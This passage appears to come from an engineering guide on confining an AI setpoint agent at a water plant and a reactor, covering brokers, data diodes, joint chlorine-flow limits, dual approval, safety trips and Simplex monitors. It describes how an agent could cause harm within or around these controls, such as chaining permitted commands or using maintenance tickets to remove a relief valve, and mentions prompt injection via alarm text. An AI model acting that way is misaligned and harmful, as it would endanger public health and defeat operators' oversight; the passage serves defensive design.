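Medam and Quinelato (2026), in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, make the same point about network rules in general: security levels "do not by themselves select a rule". They applied their method to a car plant on paper, deriving 24 security goals from 37 threats. Thirteen of those goals were within the scope of network rules, and covering 11 of them took 23 rules. Three of the rules had no equivalent in the standards they used. They haven't tested the method on a working plant, but the exercise gives some idea of how much work is left after an owner has chosen the levels.

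An identity check doesn't distinguish reads from writes, so it would treat an agent the same whether it was reading the chlorine setpoint or changing it. For an agent with valid credentials, most of the containment therefore comes from use control, which limits the commands it can issue, and restricted data flow, which limits the paths its traffic can take.

Part 3-3 of the standards makes least privilege a general constraint on the whole system, so each user should have only the permissions its task needs. Under restricted data flow, even level 1 requires a control system to be able to block email and similar messages from outside. Blocking them rules out an email-reading agent inside the control network, which closes one route for prompt injection. But the owner still has to decide what the agent's task needs, because the security levels don't specify it.

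Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, is more confident. The magazine Food Engineering quotes him as saying that a plant that follows the series should have "little risk from embedded AI", because zones and conduits allow only the communication an owner explicitly permits. This is convincing for an AI function that never communicates outside its zone. But a setpoint agent is useful only because the owner has permitted it to send commands, and much of the risk lies in those commands.

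### Treating the agent as an intruder

One remedy is to assume that a level 3 or 4 violator already controls the agent's zone, and to set the target security levels of every conduit leaving it to match. The team then doesn't have to predict why the agent might do harm, because the conduits have to withstand a skilled opponent whatever its motive. The assumption also fits the evidence that some AI agents have industrial skills.

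The amount of work depends on the number of conduits. The setpoint agent might have five, leading to the copy of the historian, the model server, the log store, the ticket system and the controllers. At level 3, each conduit needs unique identities for software, cryptographic protection of messages and central logging, which two technicians may struggle to maintain. Level 4 is much harder, and Marszal (2016) writes in *Security process hazard analysis review* that most control systems could not reach it without difficult and expensive changes to equipment and practices. Requiring level 4 only for use control, as on the chlorine conduit, is more realistic than requiring it for everything.

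This remedy fails when the agent causes harm without breaking any rule. For example, the agent could hold the chlorine at 0.5 milligrams per litre through a hot month when the water needs 0.9, and a level 4 conduit would authenticate, record and forward every command. The conduit would also forward a persuasive but wrong message to the control room, because it exists to carry messages there.

### Setting targets by consequence alone

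The other remedy is to set the level by the harm alone, regardless of the violator. Marszal describes a way to do this, the security process hazard analysis review, which starts from the hazard scenarios that the plant's engineers have already identified. For each scenario, the team asks whether someone in control of the plant's computers could cause it and also defeat every safeguard. If so, the severity of the consequence determines the level. The zone then takes the highest level that any of its scenarios requires.

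Marszal's example is a reactor in which a chemical reacts with hydrogen and releases heat. Cool hydrogen added between stages keeps the temperature down. If the hydrogen valve closes, the reaction can run away until the vessel and pipes melt. An intruder could close the valve, silence the alarms and freeze the operators' screens at normal values. The automatic shutdown runs on a PLC, so he assumes the intruder could disable it too. Under the example company's criteria, a fire that could kill one person leads to security level 2, and a toxic cloud that could kill several people off site leads to level 4.

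The team can avoid level 4 by adding a safeguard that an intruder can't reach through a computer. Marszal proposes a separate temperature sensor connected to an analogue relay, which shuts the same valve as the digital shutdown. With the relay in place, the scenario no longer requires any security level.

This approach suits agents because the team can assess what the agent could cause without estimating its motives or how often it will fail. A decimal error counts as much as an attack. The approach can also save money. *Leveraging Existing PHA Studies to Assess Cybersecurity Risk*, which promotes the same method, argues that studies starting from the control hardware often specify too much security because the teams don't understand which hazards an attack could cause. The main costs are an up-to-date hazard analysis and any physical safeguards it recommends.

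However, the method can set the level too low when used alone. In Marszal's example, a scenario with one possible death gets level 2, which assumes an attacker with generic skills. A compromised agent may have industrial skills, so it could defeat controls that meet the target. Like the draft formula, the method also yields a single level instead of one for each of the seven foundational requirements.

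A plant's hazard analysis covers its own equipment, so it may miss scenarios such as 400 batteries that reverse together and destabilise the grid. An agent with access to maintenance tickets can also defeat a mechanical safeguard that cannot be hacked, such as a relief valve, by asking a technician to remove it for repair. Even if the consequence leads to a target of level 4, the conduit will still forward any harmful command that its rules permit.

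### Using consequence first, then skill

The two remedies work better together. For each conduit leaving the agent's zone, the team can first identify the worst outcome the agent could cause while obeying every rule. If the owner can't tolerate that outcome, the engineer has to narrow the permission or add a physical safeguard, because a higher security level won't help.

For each conduit, the team then asks what could happen if the agent got around the rules. If the result would be a corrupted weekly report, level 2 is probably enough, even for a skilled agent. If people could be poisoned, the team should treat the agent as at least a level 3 violator on that conduit. The waterworks can then spend most of its money on the conduits to the controllers and the ticket system, instead of on all five.

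The security specification that the plant's managers have to approve should list the permitted actions for an agent's conduit and their worst result, as well as the vector. The chlorine entry might give the target as (3, 4, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3), the range of setpoints allowed without human approval as 0.5 to 1.0 milligrams per litre, and the worst permitted result as a dose held at either limit until an operator intervenes. If the managers can't accept that result, the engineer has to narrow the range before building the conduit.

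## Building the conduits: data out to the agent, commands back to the plant

An agent that changes setpoints needs to receive measurements from the plant and send back requests for changes. The engineer should build a separate conduit for each direction, because hardware can block every command on the path out of the plant but not on the return path, which has to carry them.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* gives official advice on such channels. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published it in January 2026 with CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies. The principles describe goals rather than minimum requirements, and they cover connections in general, so applying them to an agent takes some interpretation.

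### Copying the historian

The agent shouldn't query the plant's own historian, because every query sends a message into the control network, and the software that answers it may have flaws. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend a second historian in the DMZ. The plant's historian sends new measurements to the second one through a one-way transfer, and systems outside the plant read only from the second, through a web interface with strong authentication. Industrial protocols such as Modbus stay inside the control network.

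The NCSC advises starting every connection from inside the plant, because a computer that accepts connections has to keep a port open, and anyone who can reach the port can try to exploit the software behind it. At the waterworks, the historian would push each chlorine reading to the copy, and the firewall would refuse any connection attempt from the copy's side.

An outbound connection can still carry data both ways. Once the historian opens it, the copy can reply, and a firewall that tracks connections will let the replies through. An intruder who controls the copy could use those replies to attack the historian. The simplest remedy in the principles is a protocol that needs no replies, such as UDP, with network rules that block traffic back to the historian. This protection fails if an engineer loosens a rule during a repair and forgets to restore it.

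A data diode removes that weakness. It is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, for example an optical link with a transmitter at the plant's end and a receiver at the other. No configuration mistake can turn the receiver into a transmitter. But the historian never receives an acknowledgement, so it can't detect whether a reading arrived. The sending software can number the readings and repeat them, and the copy can raise an alarm when a number is missing. Without that alarm, if the copy stopped updating at noon, the agent could query it at three o'clock and take the noon chlorine level as current.

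### What a one-way path leaves open

If the diode is the only link between the agent's zone and the plant, the agent can't send a command to a PLC, however capable its model is. No other conduit control gives as strong a guarantee.

But the diode does not stop people from acting on the agent's bad advice or its maintenance tickets. Under the principles, owners should keep monitoring and analytics systems from controlling plant equipment directly. An advising agent behind a diode meets the literal wording of this guidance, even if the control room follows all of its advice without checking.

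The diode also doesn't filter the content of the data. It passes a malicious instruction in an alarm's free-text field just as it passes a chlorine reading. The engineer can reduce this risk with a schema, an exact description of the messages that may pass. For measurements, the schema might allow only a name from a fixed list, a number, a unit and a time.

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate prefer such "known good" checks, which allow only traffic with the expected structure and values. They also advise decoding any content hidden inside a field. For example, a field in base64, which writes arbitrary data as letters and digits, can have the right length and still contain a paragraph of text.

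An agent that explains alarms to operators may need the free text. The owner must then accept that outsiders can influence the agent's advice, and can help operators by displaying the agent's explanation beside the notes it read. The copy should otherwise hold only the measurements the agent needs, because the attacking agents in PLCBench had more success when they received richer process data.

### Why two opposed diodes are an anti-pattern

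A second diode, facing the other way, can bring commands back to the plant. The January 2026 principles call this an anti-pattern (a common design that only appears to solve the problem) if software on the more trusted side both processes the untrusted content and manages the traffic in both directions.

When a request arrives through the inward diode, software inside the control network has to read it before anything has checked it. If an intruder sends a malformed request that exploits a flaw in that software, the intruder's code runs inside the plant, on a computer that can send data out through the other diode. The intruder then has a two-way connection, much as if the owner had installed an ordinary cable. Even when both diodes work correctly, the plant's security depends on the software that reads the requests.

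The agencies contrast this with a cross domain solution. That is a set of controls for one specific data flow across a trust boundary, with hardware controls at the key points. At a minimum, the agencies expect hardware to verify the structure of untrusted content, which reduces the risk from flaws in the software that reads it.

Hardware can do this only for simple messages. A chlorine request can be simple enough, because a setpoint number, a value and an expiry time fit into a few dozen bytes. But no fixed rule about structure separates a harmless paragraph from a harmful one, so hardware can't do the same for the agent's written explanation. This gives even an owner who can't afford a cross domain solution a good reason to keep prose out of the return path.

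A small waterworks will more likely use a software broker in the DMZ. The broker receives the agent's requests, checks them and forwards only those allowed. It may have flaws too, but an intruder who exploits one gains access to the DMZ and still has to cross the boundary into the plant.

### One command through the broker

The NCSC recommends brokers for outside parties such as maintenance vendors, so that these parties never connect to plant equipment directly. It warns that the owner must keep the broker up to date and give it modern authentication. Its principles also say that obsolete products should not implement security controls, which rules out running the broker on an old spare computer.

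Suppose the managers have decided that 0.5 milligrams per litre is too little chlorine in hot weather, and have raised the agent's range to between 0.8 and 1.5. The agent may change the setpoint by 0.1 at a time, at most once every 15 minutes. At 14:00 it asks to raise the setpoint from 1.0 to 1.1. The request contains a serial number, the name of the setpoint, the old and new values, and the request's creation and expiry times.

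The table lists the checks in order. The requirement numbers and most of the names follow the Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which matches the system requirements (SRs) of part 3-3 to a general catalogue of security controls.

| Check | Condition for passing | Closest requirement in part 3-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request comes from this agent's software | SR 1.2, software process and device identification and authentication |
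| Deny by default | A rule expressly allows this agent to use this path | SR 5.2, zone boundary protection, enhancement 1 |
| Command type | The request is a write to the chlorine setpoint | SR 2.1, authorization enforcement |
| Schema | Every field has the expected form | SR 3.5, input validation |
| Range and rate | The new value is from 0.8 to 1.5, differs from the old one by 0.1, and comes at least 15 minutes after the last change | SR 2.1, and partly SR 3.5 |
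| Expiry | The request is less than two minutes old, and its number is new | Partly SR 3.8, session integrity |
| Dual approval | Two people agree, if the value is outside the usual range | SR 2.1, enhancement 4 |
| Forwarding | The plant can verify the message, and the log shows who asked | SR 3.1, communication integrity; SR 2.12, non-repudiation |

*Identity.* The agent's software proves its identity to the broker with a certificate and a secret key. Medam and Quinelato add a rule that they found no equivalent for in the standards. If software presents a valid certificate with a role that the rules don't mention, the network quarantines it and raises an alert. At the waterworks, this might happen after the vendor renames the agent in an update.

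*Deny by default.* The broker has a list of permitted requests and refuses everything else.

*Command type.* The broker has to look inside each message to see what it requests, which engineers call deep packet inspection. In Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, each message contains a number for the requested function. In the car plant example, Medam and Quinelato place a device in front of old PLCs. The device permits reads and blocks writes, along with any message it can't interpret. A setpoint agent has to write, so the waterworks needs a rule that permits writes to only one address. It is safer still for the broker to compose a new message with the approved value, so that nothing hidden in the agent's message can reach the PLC.

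A product certified for input validation may still accept an out-of-range setpoint, such as 8. The requirement mainly covers malformed inputs, such as the database commands used in SQL injection. Part 4-2, which applies the requirement to individual components, excludes human errors such as entering a valid number outside the expected range, although it mentions range checks as common practice. The engineer should therefore write the limits into the agent's permissions under SR 2.1 and test them.

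Under the rate limit, going from 1.0 to the upper limit of 1.5 takes five steps. If the broker accepts the first immediately, the fifth comes 60 minutes later, which gives the outlet sensor time to show the rise and an operator time to question it. Part 3-3's requirements against floods of messages won't stop an agent that sends one request every 15 minutes, so someone who knows the process has to set the limit on how fast a value may change.

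The old value in the request also keeps the agent from overruling an operator based on outdated information. If an operator has meanwhile changed the setpoint to 1.3, the 1.0 in the request no longer matches, and the broker refuses the request.

Each command expires after two minutes because a request might wait in a queue during a network fault and arrive after conditions in the plant have changed. SR 3.8 makes a system reject identifiers from sessions that have ended, but it applies to whole sessions rather than single commands. The serial number stops an intruder who has recorded a valid request from sending it again.

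*Forwarding.* To keep the plant's ports closed, the supervisory system opens a connection to the broker every minute and collects any approved change. This follows the advice on outbound connections, but it doesn't reduce the agent's authority, because the PLC will act on whatever the supervisory system collects. A digital signature lets the supervisory system detect any alteration in transit.

The rules can also become outdated. Suppose the managers lower the upper limit to 1.3 after a new risk assessment, but nobody updates the broker. It will go on accepting 1.5, and since nothing has failed, no alarm will sound. Medam and Quinelato propose labelling each set of rules with the version of the assessment it is based on. If the versions differ, the system flags the mismatch, and the rules can't take effect until someone reconciles it. Medam and Quinelato found no equivalent in the standards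 for this either.

### Two permitted values, one harmful combination

Separate limits on each setting can fail even if the broker enforces them perfectly. Suppose the waterworks also lets the agent set the flow through the chlorine contact tank between 10 and 20 cubic metres per minute, so that it can pump more when electricity is cheap. The plant and its settings are invented, but the disinfection requirements come from US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tables.

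Chlorine needs time to work, so engineers multiply its concentration C, in milligrams per litre, by the contact time T, in minutes, and call the product CT. The contact time is shorter than the tank's volume divided by the flow, because some water moves from inlet to outlet faster than the rest. Engineers therefore multiply the theoretical time by a baffling factor. In a worksheet from the New Mexico Environment Department (2017), an 80,000-gallon tank with baffles has a factor of 0.6. At 1,000 gallons per minute, the theoretical time is 80 minutes and the contact time is 48 minutes.

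The invented tank holds 600 cubic metres and has a factor of 0.5, so 300 cubic metres count. At the lowest permitted chlorine level and the lowest flow:

T = 300 / 10 = 30 minutes

CT = 0.8 × 30 = 24 mg·min/L

If the agent doubles the flow to 20 cubic metres per minute, which its permissions also allow, the contact time falls to 15 minutes and CT to 12.

US federal regulations (eCFR) require waterworks that use surface water to remove or inactivate at least 99.9% of the cysts of *Giardia lamblia*, an intestinal parasite. This is a 3-log reduction, since each log is a factor of ten. Suppose the filters account for 2 logs and chlorine has to supply the third.

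In the EPA's tables, as reproduced by the State of Maine, half a log requires a CT of 7 at 25°C, a pH of 7.5 and 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre. One log requires twice as much, or 14. Because the 7 is rounded, the exact requirement for one log could be anywhere from 13 to 15, and a cautious engineer will use 15.

A CT of 24 meets the requirement. A CT of 12 doesn't, because chlorine then achieves only about 0.8 log of inactivation, and 16% of the cysts that reach the tank survive instead of 10%. Each of the agent's two requests passed every check in the broker.

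The engineer can prevent this with a joint limit. To allow for sensor errors, suppose the owner adds a margin of 20% to the requirement, which makes it 18. With a flow of Q cubic metres per minute:

C × 300 / Q ≥ 18

C ≥ 0.06 × Q

The table rounds the result up to the agent's steps of 0.1 and keeps the general minimum of 0.8.

| Flow (m³/min) | Contact time (min) | Lowest permitted chlorine (mg/L) | CT at that level |
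|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| 12.5 | 24 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| 17.5 | 17.1 | 1.1 | 18.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 1.2 | 18 |

The order of the commands now matters. Before an agent can move to full flow, it has to raise the chlorine setpoint from 0.8 to 1.2, which takes four steps and at least 45 minutes. The broker should then wait for the measured concentration to reach the setpoint before it allows the full flow. When lowering both, the agent has to reduce the flow before the chlorine. The EPA's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking* (1999) bases the calculation on measured chlorine, peak hourly flow, temperature and pH, so the broker needs these readings from sensors the agent can't alter.

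The rate limit can also delay a necessary change. If firefighters open several hydrants, the flow may double. The agent would be right to ask for 1.2 immediately, but the broker would hold it to one step every 15 minutes. The limits should therefore apply only to the agent. An operator can enter 1.2 directly, or the PLC can raise the dose in proportion to the flow by a rule that the agent can't change.

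Temperature changes the result even more than flow. For water at 0.5°C or colder, with a pH of 7.5 and 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the Illinois General Assembly's *Percent Inactivation of G. Lamblia Cysts* gives a 3-log CT of 246, or 82 for one log. The waterworks has a CT of 24 at its lowest flow, so it would fail even if the agent changed nothing. Reaching 82 in 30 minutes would take at least 2.7 milligrams per litre, far above the agent's upper limit. The joint limit above is valid only in warm water, and in winter the owner needs a lower flow, more tank volume or a different chlorine range.

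Raising the pH from 7.5 to 8.0 increases the 3-log value from 246 to 295. If the agent can also adjust the pH, the joint limit should cover that permission too. Illinois allows operators to interpolate between the values in its tables, but those who don't must use the value for the lower temperature and the higher pH. A broker can follow the same cautious rule, which is easier to program and check than interpolation.

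### Harmful sequences of valid commands

In other cases, a sequence of commands is harmful even though every intermediate state is harmless. Starting a large pump once is normal, but starting it 20 times in an hour can overheat the motor. An agent allowed to open and close ten valves can put them in 1,024 combinations, and it can operate each valve once in more than 3.6 million orders, which is too many for any team to review.

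The engineer can limit the agent to a few high-level commands. For example, the agent requests a switch from pump A to pump B, and the PLC operates the valves by running a sequence that engineers have tested. This is usually the best choice for starting, stopping and changing over equipment. The agent loses some flexibility, but it rarely needs it for these tasks.

For continuous adjustments, the broker can record past commands and limit their total. The chlorine rule allows 96 changes a day, but a well-behaved agent may need only five. A daily limit of ten would leave some margin, and an agent that reached it would attract attention. A broker can also first test each request in a simulation of the plant, as the Korean coagulant system does, but this catches only the kinds of harm that the simulation includes.

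Joint limits also conflict with some of the advice on separation. If one agent sets the chlorine and another sets the flow, each through its own broker, neither broker can check the combination. The engineer can send both requests through one broker, but then anyone who compromises that broker can affect both values. When two values are dangerous together, the shared broker is the better choice, because separate brokers would allow the harmful combination even without an attack.

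### Encrypted traffic

A broker can check only what it can read. Encrypting the connection all the way from the agent to the supervisory system protects messages from tampering, but it also hides their contents from any firewall in between. The firewall can still read the two addresses and measure the amount of traffic, but it can't check whether a setpoint is 0.8 or 8.

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate note that deep packet inspection of encrypted traffic requires a device that intercepts and decrypts it. That device has to be fully trustworthy, because an intruder who controls it can read or alter everything that passes through. For an agent's conduit, the simplest arrangement is two encrypted connections, one from the agent to the broker and one from the supervisory system to the broker. The broker is an endpoint of both, so no other device has to intercept the traffic to inspect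 it.

The broker is a valuable target because it holds readable requests and has the authority to approve them, so the supervisory system or the PLC should apply the same range check. An intruder who takes over the broker could then still choose the worst permitted value, but couldn't send an out-of-range value such as 8. The people who maintain the agent shouldn't also administer the broker, because one stolen password could then give access to both.

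The engineer may be able to leave traffic inside the plant unencrypted. Under the principles, authentication and integrity are essential in field networks, and encryption is critical where traffic crosses the network's boundary. If the supervisory system signed its commands to the PLC but didn't encrypt them, the PLC would be able to detect any tampering, and monitoring equipment could still read the commands.

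### Whether human approvers catch errors

At the waterworks, the broker refuses any setpoint below 0.6 or above 2.0. If a setpoint is within those limits but outside the agent's usual range, the broker asks two people to approve it. The agent's own request shouldn't count as one of the two approvals. Dual approval works poorly for urgent changes, since the second person may be asleep. A request that waits for people needs a longer expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes. The broker should repeat all its other checks after the second approval because the flow may have changed.

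There is little evidence on how often control room staff would notice a bad request from an agent. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that look for security weaknesses in a simulated control network for small nuclear reactors. People remain involved in decisions on actions that affect the system, because fully autonomous responses often lack awareness of the context. But the paper also describes operators as "constrained by scale, limited visibility, and cognitive load". Its evaluation compared AI models on depth of reasoning, response time and cost, and did not measure how many harmful actions the people stopped.

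Without data, any estimate of how much a second approver helps depends heavily on how independently the two people are assumed to judge. Suppose each person misses 10% of bad requests. If they judge independently, both miss 1%. But if, half the time, the second person sees the first approval and agrees without looking, the second person misses 55% of the bad requests that the first one missed, and 5.5% of all bad requests get through. That is better than the 10% that would get through with one approver, but the owner may be expecting 1%.

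The owner can improve these odds by designing the approval screen to hide the first person's decision from the second. The screen should also show the measured chlorine, the flow and the resulting CT from a source the agent can't write to, and show the agent's explanation only after the approver has seen those figures. Approvals should also be rare. If the broker handles everything from 0.8 to 1.5 without approval, staff may see only a few requests a month and have time to think about each one.

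The owner can also measure how often staff miss bad requests by occasionally inserting one that the broker will never forward. If staff catch 18 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A small waterworks might need years to get a precise figure. Until then, it is safer to set the outer limits of 0.6 and 2.0 as if staff will approve every request between them.

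Many plants also have break-glass accounts, which bypass normal controls in an emergency. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate say any attempt to use one should trigger the highest level of alarm. An agent should never have such an account, because it could use the account to skip the broker and both approvers.

### Closing the conduit without stopping the process

Staff need a way to shut the return path quickly. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance list for a supervisory control product, lists two relevant enhancements to boundary protection, island mode and fail close. In island mode, the control system cuts its connections across the boundary and runs by itself, for example when staff suspect an attack. With fail close, the boundary device blocks all traffic if it breaks down. Both apply from security level 3, the target for the chlorine conduit.

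The term "fail closed" can confuse process engineers, who also use it for a valve that shuts when it loses power. A conduit that fails closed only blocks messages, while a chlorine valve that fails closed stops disinfection.

Part 3-3 doesn't allow security measures to harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports an exception. ISASecure, the certification programme for the ISA/IEC 62443 standards, lists these functions as the safety instrumented function, the control function, and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment. At the waterworks, closing the agent's conduit must therefore leave the PLC dosing chlorine and the operator's screen working. Otherwise, staff will hesitate to disconnect the agent even when they suspect something is wrong.

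The engineer has to decide what happens to the setpoint after the conduit closes. SR 3.6, deterministic output, concerns a similar problem, in which a controller that can't operate normally has to put its outputs into a predetermined state. The Secure Controls Framework found no counterpart for this requirement in its general catalogue, probably because a frozen office computer doesn't leave a pump running. The standards describe four options, which suit the chlorine setpoint to different degrees:

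- *Unpowered.* Dosing stops, which is unacceptable for drinking water.
- *Hold.* The PLC keeps the last approved value. This is simple, but if that value is 0.8 and the flow later doubles, CT falls to 12.
- *Fixed.* The PLC changes to a value the owner has chosen. A value of 1.2 satisfies the joint limit at every permitted flow in warm water, at the cost of some extra chlorine.
- *Dynamic.* The PLC calculates the value from the current flow. This wastes less chlorine but depends on a working flow sensor.

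Holding the last value is usually fine for a fault of a few minutes. For a longer closure, the fixed value of 1.2 is a better default at this waterworks, with a separate protective trip in case the dosing itself fails.

The principles describe isolating a single service, so staff could close only the agent's return path and leave a vendor's maintenance access open. If they have to isolate the whole site, a diode may let measurements keep flowing out, because nothing can come back through it. Engineers elsewhere could then still see the chlorine level while they investigate the agent. Staff should practise both kinds of closure.

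While the conduit is closed, the agent may send dozens of requests based on conditions that no longer exist when it reopens. The two-minute expiry removes them from the queue, but the agent's notes may still list them as completed. Before the broker accepts new requests, staff should make sure the agent has read the current setpoint, flow and chlorine level.

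## Protection and fallback control the agent cannot reach

A broker's rules can be wrong, so the engineer also has to plan for harmful commands that get through, and for the agent to stop working. In both cases the plant still needs its essential functions: safety, control, and the operator's ability to see and command the equipment. None of these should depend on the agent.

The engineer can check this by listing what each function uses and looking for anything the agent supplies or can change. At the waterworks, the chlorine loop passes this check because the PLC can dose at a fixed setpoint by itself. The operator's screen fails the check if the agent sorts the alarms, because a broken agent may show an empty list that the operator would read as no alarms. The original alarms therefore need a path to the screen that bypasses the agent.

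*Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, 2024) recommends that owners define how far equipment can keep operating when it loses something it relies on, such as a network connection. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate similarly advise that every process that uses AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that determine when. For the chlorine agent, the owner might set the threshold at three refused requests in an hour, or at process data more than five minutes old.

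### How a safety instrumented system works

A hypothetical chemical reactor produces heat as it runs and normally operates at 150°C. A controller holds the temperature by adjusting the cooling water, and an agent changes the setpoints for temperature and feed to get more product per hour. Above about 200°C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the vessel may burst.

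The reactor has a safety instrumented system to prevent this. Three sensors measure the temperature, and a logic solver, a small controller built for safety duties, compares each reading with a trip limit of 180°C. If at least two readings exceed the limit, the logic solver cuts power to a valve on the feed line, and a spring closes the valve. With this voting rule, one faulty sensor can neither shut down production nor prevent a shutdown. The valve needs power to stay open, so a broken wire also stops the feed.

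A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. Years may pass between demands, and a valve can stick open during that time without any sign. Technicians therefore test the whole system at regular intervals, and engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the reactor needs its trip once every ten years, and the trip fails 1 time in 100 when needed. We would then expect 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 failures a year, or one every thousand years.

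### What independence requires

That multiplication is valid only if the cause of the demand leaves the trip intact. Suppose the controller and the trip share their temperature sensors, and a tenth of all demands occur because the sensors read too low. On those demands the trip also receives the low reading, so it always fails:

0.1 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.0109 failures a year

The shared sensors make failures about 11 times as frequent, even though these sensors cause only a tenth of the demands. An agent that can change a sensor's calibration can create the same problem without a hardware fault.

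| Part | Problem if control and safety share it | Independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One wrong reading misleads both | Separate sensors, whose calibration the agent can't change |
| Logic | One fault or bad program change disables both | A separate logic solver, preferably of a different design |
| Shut-off valve | The valve that caused the problem may be the one that has to stop it | A second valve that only the safety system can operate |
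| Engineering access | Anyone who can program the controller can also program the trip | A dedicated workstation and accounts, with no agent software |
| Network | An intruder in the control zone can reach the logic solver | No path in, and a one-way link out for status data |

ISAGCA notes that safety may require physical separation where logical separation would otherwise be enough. For the network, this means using separate cables and switches, because a configuration mistake can join two virtual networks that share them.

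Identical copies can fail together, as with the five battery agents. According to *GURU* (2026), software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants, and the established defence is to use different designs.

Technicians also need to bypass a trip while they test it. An agent should not be able to set a bypass, and a maintenance ticket from an agent shouldn't be enough to authorise one. While a sensor is out of service for repair, the owner can suspend the agent's write access.

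### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders gained remote access to the engineering workstation for the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. From there they used malware, later known as Triton, to try to change the programs in the safety controllers. The plant had separate safety controllers, but the workstation used to program them was reachable over the network. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but staff had left it in the position that allows them.

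Some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the process down safely, and nobody was hurt. A similar shutdown two months earlier had looked like an equipment fault, and the plant had restarted. After the second shutdown, the owner called in investigators, who found the malware. The security company FireEye judged that the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. In 2020, the US government imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute that it linked to the malware.

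For a plant with an agent, the most useful lesson from this history concerns the engineering workstation. An owner may install a programming assistant on a workstation that serves both the ordinary PLCs and the safety controllers, because the same engineer looks after both. The assistant could then change both a control loop and the trip that protects it. Keeping the safety controller's key switch in the locked position and storing the key in a cabinet prevents this at almost no cost. Staff should also treat an unexplained trip as a possible intrusion or act of the agent before they restart.

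### Limits built into the equipment

Some protection has no software for an agent to change. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it. A bolt can keep a control valve from opening beyond 60%. An analogue relay like the one Marszal proposes can close a valve without any program.

Pump size is a limit of the same kind. At the waterworks, the highest setpoint that two approvers can allow is 2.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the highest flow the agent can set is 20 cubic metres per minute. One milligram per litre equals one gram per cubic metre, so the dosing pump needs to deliver at most 40 grams of chlorine per minute. If the owner buys a pump of exactly that capacity, the highest possible dose at the lowest flow of 10 cubic metres per minute is:

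40 / 10 = 4 milligrams per litre

This happens to equal the US limit for chlorine in drinking water, which applies to the yearly average. Every computer in the plant would accept a setpoint of 8 mg/L, but the pump could still produce no more than 4 mg/L. With an oversized pump that delivers 200 grams per minute, the same mistake could produce 8 mg/L, and a fault in the PLC could produce 20 mg/L.

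The smaller pump doesn't prevent underdosing, and at full flow it can't deliver more than 2.0 on a day when polluted water needs a higher dose. The owner could keep a second pump that only a person can start, using a switch beside it.

Mechanical devices also protect only under the conditions they were designed for. An engineer may have sized the reactor's relief valve for a cooling-water failure at normal feed. If the agent can raise the feed to its maximum, the same failure will produce more gas than the valve can release. Before the agent gets write access, the engineer should check the size of each relief valve against the worst combination of settings the agent can command. If a valve is too small, limiting the feed with the bolt on the feed valve costs less than replacing the vessel.

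### A simple controller that takes over early

A trip stops production, so it is better to correct the process before one occurs. In the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance, a complex controller runs the process as long as a simple one could still return it to a safe state. *GURU* credits the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha and describes later uses in aircraft and spacecraft.

The design combines a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have fully verified, and a monitor that selects which of the two has control. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, so an AI agent can fill that role. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that design, testing and verification can't guarantee that a learning system will behave only as its developers anticipated.

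The monitor switches when the process is about to leave the region from which the simple controller can bring it back. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a monitor for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Its state x consists of two angles and their two speeds. The monitor combines them into one number:

instability index = xᵀPx

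P is a matrix of weights calculated from the physics of the pendulum and its simple controller. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region where, according to the model, recovery is certain. When the index reaches 1, the monitor hands control to the simple controller, and it returns control to the neural network only when the index has fallen below 0.1. Without the gap between these thresholds, the two controllers might alternate many times a second.

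At the reactor, the monitor has to switch well before the trip limit because cooling takes time. Suppose the temperature can rise by at most 0.2°C per second. The monitor takes a reading every 5 seconds, the cooling valve needs 25 seconds to open fully, and the temperature then climbs another 4°C before it turns:

0.2 × (5 + 25) + 4 = 10°C

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller at 170°C or lower to keep the reactor below its trip limit of 180°C. If it switches at 175°C, the reactor will trip even if the simple controller works correctly.

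Temperature alone may not be enough to define the region. If an agent feeds in chemicals faster than they react, unreacted material builds up while the reactor still shows 150°C. When that material reacts, the temperature rises much faster than the calculation allows for. The monitor therefore also needs an estimate of the unreacted material, based on flow sensors the agent can't alter.

A single bad command can also carry a system out of the safe region between two checks, so Nesti and colleagues explain that a monitor should check the predicted next state instead of the current one. They left out the prediction for the pendulum because its control cycle lasts only 4 milliseconds and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. The omission caused no trouble in their tests. A reactor changes slowly enough for the monitor to run the prediction, so the monitor's designer has less reason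 to omit it.

When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network drove it towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back. The researchers also tested a rover that drove along corridors under speed limits that tightened near obstacles. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the neural network's maximum speed, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

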